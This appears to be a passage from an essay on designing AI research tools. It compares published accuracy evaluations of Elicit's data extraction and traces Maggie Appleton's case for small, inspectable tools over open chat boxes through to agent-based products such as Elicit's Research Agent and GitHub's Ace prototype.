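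Elicit uses a similar design. Its May 2026 announcement of a new version of its systematic review product promised that every extracted value would be one click from the quotation, table or figure behind it. This is a good way to catch misreadings. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues found that the software often mistook a mention of ethics approval for a registered study protocol. Anyone who reads the quoted sentence can see that it is about ethics. The software also missed the funding statement in most papers, and because there is then no passage to click on, the user has to search the paper.

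Lagisz and colleagues also ran the same extractions from a second account. Of 536 values, about 90% matched the first run. The supporting quotations matched in only 200 cases (37%), differed in 248, and were missing from at least one run in the other 88. (The abstract gives 46% as the matching share, but that appears to be the share that differed.) The written reasoning matched in 30%. Different sentences can support the same value, so a changed quotation may still be a good one. A quotation can show the user where to look in the paper, but it may not be what led the model to its answer.

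### How accurate is Elicit?

Researchers usually test Elicit by giving it papers from which people have already extracted the data. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* (Meliante, Coco and colleagues, 2025) used four reviews about glaucoma. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) used 30 articles from three health reviews. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) used 20 trials from a nursing database. Lagisz and colleagues used seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues at Pfizer and Elicit, used Cochrane reviews, a long-running series of systematic reviews in medicine.

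| Evaluation | Date of the test | Answers | Result for Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meliante and colleagues | February 2023 | 1,274 | 51.4% accurate, 13.7% imprecise, 22.4% missing, 12.5% wrong |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | July 2024 | 90 | 92.2% for precision, recall and F1 |
| Bianchi and colleagues | August–September 2024 | 140 | 29.3% fuller than the human version, 20.7% equal, 45.7% partially equal, 4.3% deviating |
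| Lagisz and colleagues | Last run June 2025 | 536 per repeat run | 86.6%, 85.6% and 82.1% accurate in three runs |
| Tang and colleagues | Presented November 2026 | 319 | 95.6% accurate |

Precision is the share of returned values that are right. Recall, as Helms Andersen and colleagues calculated it, is the share of all the values they wanted that the model got right, and F1 combines the two. On the same articles, ChatGPT scored 90.9% for precision, 88.8% for recall and 89.9% for F1, close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

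Part of the spread comes from changes in the product. The glaucoma paper came out in September 2025, but according to its methods section the research was done in February 2023, a month before GPT-4. At that time, Elicit's search found only 26 of the 106 papers in the four reviews. Tang and colleagues report that it now finds, on average, 95% of the studies in a Cochrane review. But updates don't always help. Lagisz and colleagues got the lowest of their three scores after Elicit had moved every account to its "high accuracy" mode.

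Scoring rules matter at least as much. In the nursing comparison, Elicit succeeded half the time if partially equal answers count as failures, and 96% of the time if only deviating answers do. Helms Andersen and colleagues counted an answer as correct even if one data point was missing. Without that allowance, Elicit would have got 80 of 90 right, or 89%.

The questions also varied in difficulty. Elicit identified the study design correctly in all 30 health articles but scored 77% on the variable specific to each review's main outcome. In the nursing trials, its account of the treatment's effects only partly matched the human one in 19 of 20 cases. Tang and colleagues tested methods, participants and interventions but not results, so their 95.6% doesn't cover how well the treatment worked, which is probably the column a doctor would care about most.

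On 6 May 2026 Elicit announced 96% extraction accuracy, along with its search and screening scores, "across 994 Cochrane reviews", but the matching figures from Tang and colleagues show that the extraction test used only 28 reviews. With 319 answers, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93% to 98%, even if we treat every answer as independent. The result is still good, and well above the older ones.

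Users who write their own instructions for a column and adjust them until they work on the first few papers should also expect worse results on the rest. Lagisz and colleagues refined prompts for 90 variables on eight papers per review, and 70 of them passed a threshold of 87% accuracy. Only 48 of those 70 passed again on new papers.

### Which errors will a user notice?

Accuracy doesn't measure how easily a user can find the errors. In the glaucoma study, a tool called ChatPDF was more accurate than Elicit, at 60.3%, but it also gave more wrong answers, 187 to Elicit's 159, because it left fewer blanks. A user who sees a blank cell knows to look at the paper, but can't spot a wrong number just by looking at it.

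Some wrong numbers are also harder to catch than others. Helms Andersen and colleagues found seven confabulations (their preferred word for hallucinations), four from Elicit and three from ChatGPT. Most included a value that appeared nowhere in the article, so searching the PDF would reveal the error. But one of Elicit's was a real number from the article with the wrong label. A hurried checker who searches for that number will find it and assume the answer is correct.

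The number of wrong answers in a table also depends on how often the underlying model guesses instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses 60% of the time and the second 5%, and both decline the rest. The first model's user then has 24 wrong answers to find, compared with 2 for the second.

### What checking costs

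Checking each step helps in principle. A chain of five independent steps, each right 95% of the time, gives a correct answer about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If a checker corrects half the errors at each step, each step becomes 97.5% reliable and the chain gives a correct answer about 88% of the time (0.975⁵). This cuts the share of wrong answers roughly in half, but someone has to make five checks for every answer.

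Someone checking a table of 200 papers and 10 columns has 2,000 cells to check. At the 95.6% accuracy that Tang and colleagues report, 88 of them are wrong. Checking each cell against its source might take 30 seconds, or nearly 17 hours for the whole table, and the checker would find an error about once in every 23 cells. Staying alert is hard when errors are that infrequent, and a checker who misses half of them leaves 44 in the table. If each cell depended on five separate steps, inspecting every step would require 10,000 checks and take about 83 hours. Cells marked "not reported" take longer because the checker has to look through the whole paper to confirm that a figure is absent.

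Checking an AI's work can still take less time than doing the work by hand. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods during six real reviews, with 63 studies and 9,341 pieces of data. Extraction by Claude with a human check was 91.0% accurate, against 89.0% for people working without AI, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study. But 9% of the data was still wrong after a person had checked it. Missed items were the most common error in both groups, and they are the errors that source links help least to find.

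Comparing two independent extractions is an easier way to decide which items to check, and it doesn't require seeing how the model reasoned. At least one of Elicit and ChatGPT made an error on 20 of the 90 items that Helms Andersen and colleagues tested, but they made the same error on only one. Someone who compared the two tables and opened the papers only where the tables differed could have caught nearly all the other errors, though differences in wording would have caused some false alarms. Both Helms Andersen and colleagues and Lagisz and colleagues recommend a version of this in which a person and the AI extract the data separately and another person resolves any differences.

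## Should products offer small tools or an open text box?

Appleton thinks many designers leave too much of the thinking to their users as well as their models. Her example is an empty text box labelled "Magic AI" that can supposedly do anything. Users have to work out what the product is for, what it can do and what they should do with it, then learn to phrase requests that get good results.

The open text box has no affordances, the features of an object that show what someone can do with it. A door handle's shape, for example, suggests gripping and pulling. The box also makes the product seem able to do more than it can. Appleton imagines asking it for a large cappuccino in 30 minutes. An agent with access to a delivery service could place that order today, but the box would look the same without that access. Better models don't solve this problem and may make it worse, because the number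 of possible requests grows while the box still doesn't show what they are.

### Spell-check-sized tools

Appleton prefers "spell-check sized" tools. A spell-checker does one job, and its users know what to give it and what they will get back. In one of her writing prototypes, a writer highlights a passage and picks from a short list of commands. The highlight determines which text the model works on, and the list shows what the model can do.

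Her second example is TextFX, which Google released on 2 August 2023. She first gave the talk in June, so she must have added this example later. In *How it's Made*, Wade (2023) describes how Google's team watched the rapper Lupe Fiasco take language apart and put it back together. According to The Hard Copy's *TextFx from Google*, Wade had expected Fiasco to want a model that wrote lyrics, but Fiasco asked for help exploring the possibilities around a word.

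TextFX became ten separate tools. 9to5Google's *Try out Google 'TextFX' and its 10 creative AI tools for rappers* describes one that writes similes, one called Explode that breaks a word into similar-sounding phrases, and one called Unexpect that makes a scene stranger. The user chooses the operation and supplies the word or scene. TextFX combines this structured interface with output that can be very squishy and unpredictable.

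The third example, by Amelia Wattenberger, lays colours over a draft to show how long the sentences are, how happy or sad they sound, and how concrete or abstract the language is. It doesn't generate or change any text. Ordinary code can measure sentence length, but the model estimates tone, and the writer can compare that estimate with their own reading of the sentence.

Tools like these depend on a model's ability to place text on many scales, such as formal to casual. Appleton demonstrates this by having GPT-4 rewrite a sentence to be more cat-like and then more dog-like. *Textoshop* (2024) builds on this ability with controls borrowed from drawing software. A writer can pick a tone from a colour wheel, shorten a passage by resizing it, or hide part of a text by putting it on a separate layer. Dragging a point towards "casual" is easier than describing a tone as "slightly less formal than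 that, but not chatty".

### Daemons, Branches and Epi

Appleton sketched three more alternatives to chat in *Language Model Sketchbook, or Why I Hate Chatbots*. Despite the title, she calls chat flexible, familiar, easy to implement and a great solution in many cases. She also calls it "the lazy solution" because designers choose it before considering anything else.

Daemons are characters that wait in the background while someone writes. One plays devil's advocate, another gives compliments, and others condense ideas or fetch evidence. A daemon might highlight a sentence and ask the writer to defend it. The suggestion fades if the writer ignores it.

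Branches helps users explore the causes and possible consequences of an event. The model suggests these from its training, and Appleton tells users to double-check them. Relying on the model's training fits poorly with her advice to use models as tiny reasoning engines on trusted texts. A narrow interface can make a request clearer without making the answer more reliable.

Epi is a writing tool that puts its commands in the right-click menu. Users can ask it to rephrase a sentence, criticise an idea, look for evidence, suggest research questions or point out assumptions. Appleton introduces it by conceding that researchers and non-fiction writers could use a more general assistant. Epi can help them with nearly as much as a chatbot could, but its menu shows users what they can ask for.

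### Wattenberger's case against chat

Wattenberger makes the same complaint about affordances in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*. Gloves are shaped like hands, and their material shows what they protect against, but a chatbot's input looks like a search box, a login form or a credit card field. People learn which prompts work, but each person has to learn this separately.

She then breaks down a typical prompt, in which someone who wants a dream interpreted tells the model what role to play, how to respond, what to avoid and what kind of information to give, all before describing the dream. Wattenberger would turn much of this setup into controls. Her experimental writing tutor has settings for the type of writing, the author, the intended feel and the author's influences. Her team's Copilot for Docs, a prototype for reading technical documentation, has sliders that tailor an answer to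 the reader, since a new developer needs a different explanation from an experienced one.

Chat is also poorly suited to revision. Wattenberger asked ChatGPT to improve a paragraph from Thoreau's *Walden*, then to make the language more active. Each time it returned a whole new paragraph, and she had to scroll back and forth to see what had changed. A chatbot's user has to stop and evaluate after every request, unlike a painter, who chooses when to work close to the canvas and when to step back.

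Wattenberger's last objection is that there is a "No man's land" between tools that people direct and machines that do everything, where a person still makes decisions but no longer controls the outcome. This matters more now that agents work alone for long stretches. But she concedes at the end that designers could keep chat and add controls and information to it.

Both designers argue from experience and examples, and neither measured whether people do better with small tools. The user test in *AI Chains* is only indirect evidence for small tools, because it changed both how the system divided the work and what users saw.

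### What an open text box does better

Small tools only cover needs that a designer foresaw and thought worth building for. If a tool takes 200 hours to build and saves two minutes of prompting per use, it takes 6,000 uses to save as much time as it took to build. For a request that comes up 50 times a year, that would take 120 years, so nobody will build a tool for it, but users can still type the request into a text box.

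Users also have to learn menus. *Chatbots and Human Conversation* (2024) places menus in a long line of systems, starting with punch cards, that required people to learn the computer's language. Someone who doesn't know what "semantic chain" means in TextFX may not find a button with that label useful, but could describe the effect they want in a chat. If the reply isn't what they wanted, they can say so in the next message, but this only helps if they can see what went wrong.

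People have also had three years to practice using chatbots since the talk. The Ryan Institute's podcast cites a Pew study in which about half of American adults used one. This weakens the claim that a text box leaves people with no idea where to start, though it doesn't show that chat is the best interface for what they were doing. In her later essay, Wattenberger suggests giving newcomers a rigid interface that becomes more flexible as they learn. She still finds that ChatGPT can feel "too soft", and proposes that models assemble interfaces from ready-made parts such as email lists and calendars. The model would choose and arrange the parts, but each would behave predictably.

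A text box can now produce small tools too. In *my chrome extensions are just prompts*, Kinlan (2026) describes Prompt in a Box, a project he uses to make Chrome extensions by writing out what they should do. Each extension is a little agent meant to do one thing well. If writing the description takes half an hour, a tool that saves two minutes per use makes up that time after 15 uses instead of 6,000. By 2024, Appleton was already interested in software that people make for themselves, and she gave a talk that year called "Home-Cooked Software and Barefoot Developers". But people who make their own tools also take on the designer's job of finding out where the tools fail.

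Appleton's preference for specific tools still seems right for tasks that people repeat often and that produce a known kind of result. It is much less convincing for occasional requests. Tools are also now easy enough to make that users no longer have to wait for a designer to build them.

### Elicit adds an agent

Elicit has moved towards the general assistant since Appleton left in June 2024. In *Leaving Elicit*, she says she still believed in the product but left because of the eight-hour time difference with California, too little work in person and the lack of a senior designer to learn from.

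When Elicit (2025) launched its Research Agent in December, it said that systematic review "isn't sufficient for all research needs". Someone comparing drugs may need regulatory filings and press releases as well as journal papers, and may want a written summary instead of a table. The company kept its structured review product for work that needs a fixed procedure.

Users of the agent began by choosing one of four workflows, such as mapping a competitive landscape or analysing clinical trials, rather than with a blank box. They then picked an output format and described what they wanted. The agent asked which sources to prioritise and where the limits of the topic lay. These questions partly serve as affordances, because they show users which choices they have. The software then turned the request into a program and ran it while the user watched which sources it consulted. Afterwards the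 user could ask for changes by chat.

On 30 September 2026, Elicit went further and began moving its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data into the agent as "skills". Elicit (2026) argues that this lets researchers search, extract and analyse without switching tools. The small tools still exist, but people now use them through a conversation. The same update introduced Routines, which run on a schedule and email the results. A user reviews the proposed instructions before starting a Routine, which then needs "no active involvement". Appleton recommended much closer human supervision in April 2023.

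In July, Elicit released a programming interface that lets developers control every step of a systematic review, from the search strategy to the final report. The company seems to have concluded that researchers need both small tools and an open text box, depending on how much of the procedure they must be able to defend.

### Appleton after Elicit

Appleton's 2025 essay on chatbots and the Enlightenment adds an objection that the talk didn't make. Appleton says the essay is about sycophancy, passivity and "the case for more intellectually challenging companions". It takes up a historian's argument from *The New York Times*, which Delight Springs' *A.I. Is Shedding Enlightenment Values* (2025) quotes at length. The historian argues that readers of a book have to follow its questions and put their own convictions at risk, while chatbot users choose the questions and steer the inquiry towards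 their own interests.

On this view, a text box can serve people badly even when they know what to ask. Small tools could help by building in a challenge, as the devil's advocate in Daemons does, but people who prefer flattery can ignore the challenge until it fades. *AI enlightenment sycophancy*, a reader's notes on the essay, raises the difficult question of which kinds of friction improve reasoning without driving people away. In a passage that de Vries quotes, Appleton writes that current interfaces, "generic or tailored", don't yet support AI well as an intellectual partner.

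Appleton joined GitHub Next, GitHub's experimental research team, in October 2025, and her thinking about agents changed with the work. In *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale* (January 2026), she reviewed Gas Town, a system by the programmer Steve Yegge that runs dozens of coding agents at once. The user talks mainly to an agent called the Mayor, which writes no code and assigns tasks to other agents, each with one role. She found the system badly designed overall but liked this division of roles. Giving an agent a single job allows a more precise prompt and tighter limits on what it can access or change, which is close to her 2023 argument for small model calls. But she also approved of the open conversation with the Mayor, because it saves the user from switching between dozens of agents.

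Yegge says he has never looked at the code. Appleton thought most serious work still required developers to stay close to it, though she expected to change her mind within a year or two as tests and other safeguards improved. How close they should stay depends partly on the stakes, since a broken picture on a blog matters less than a wrong drug dose. It also depends on the task. Appleton still adjusts visual styling by hand because that is often quicker than describing how an animation should feel.

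### A group chat with things to inspect

Appleton presented Ace, her team's research prototype, in *One Developer, Two Dozen Agents, Zero Alignment* (2026). Ace's sessions are group chats where several people and a coding agent work together. Each session has its own cloud computer and its own copy of the code, so changes in one session don't interfere with work in another.

The chat took up only part of the screen. When Appleton asked the agent to turn a demo app purple, the change appeared in a live preview beside the conversation, and she could open a list of the changed lines of code. A colleague joining later could read every prompt behind the current version. A summary in the corner showed everyone's recent changes.

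For a larger feature, the agent first wrote a plan that the whole team could edit. One colleague suggested a dropdown menu in place of a row of buttons, and another updated the requirements. Appleton asked the agent to build the feature only after these changes. She waited because an agent can turn a reported issue into finished code within minutes, so colleagues often first see the work when it is too late to question the idea. Agents also can't learn from the code what a company can afford or what its users have complained about.

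Although Ace puts a chatbot back at the centre of the product, Appleton seems to have moved inspection from single model calls to plans and results rather than retreated from the 2023 talk. She doesn't discuss the change in those terms. A person using the magnesium chain checks whether each step worked, while a team using Ace checks whether the task is worth doing and then reviews the result. The panels around the chat also address several of Wattenberger's complaints, since users can see what changed without comparing two long replies.

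Chat alone would make that hard. When GitHub (2026) announced wider access to its Copilot app in June, it acknowledged that people working with agents end up reading transcripts, searching for the change that matters and repeating their corrections. GitHub was promoting the app as a way to help with this, but its description fits the problem Appleton was trying to solve.

This approach suits software unusually well because people can run it. They can see whether a theme is purple, and a failed test points to a fault. A wrong sample size in a table looks just like a right one, so a literature tool that showed only its plan and finished table would lose much of what the 2023 method offered. Code also has hidden errors, such as security flaws that a preview won't reveal. Appleton's demonstration stopped at the request to build the planned feature, so it didn't show whether the agent followed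 the plan. Ace was still a research prototype when her colleague Gazit (2026) presented it later that year in *Realtime multiplayer, automation, and you!*

Appleton has become much more willing to delegate to agents than she was in 2023, when she would have wanted to see the intermediate steps. Elkington (2026), in *Fortune-Telling-and-Speculative-Design*, quotes her as saying that agents "can now draw the rest of the owl", referring to a joke drawing lesson that goes straight from two circles to a finished bird.
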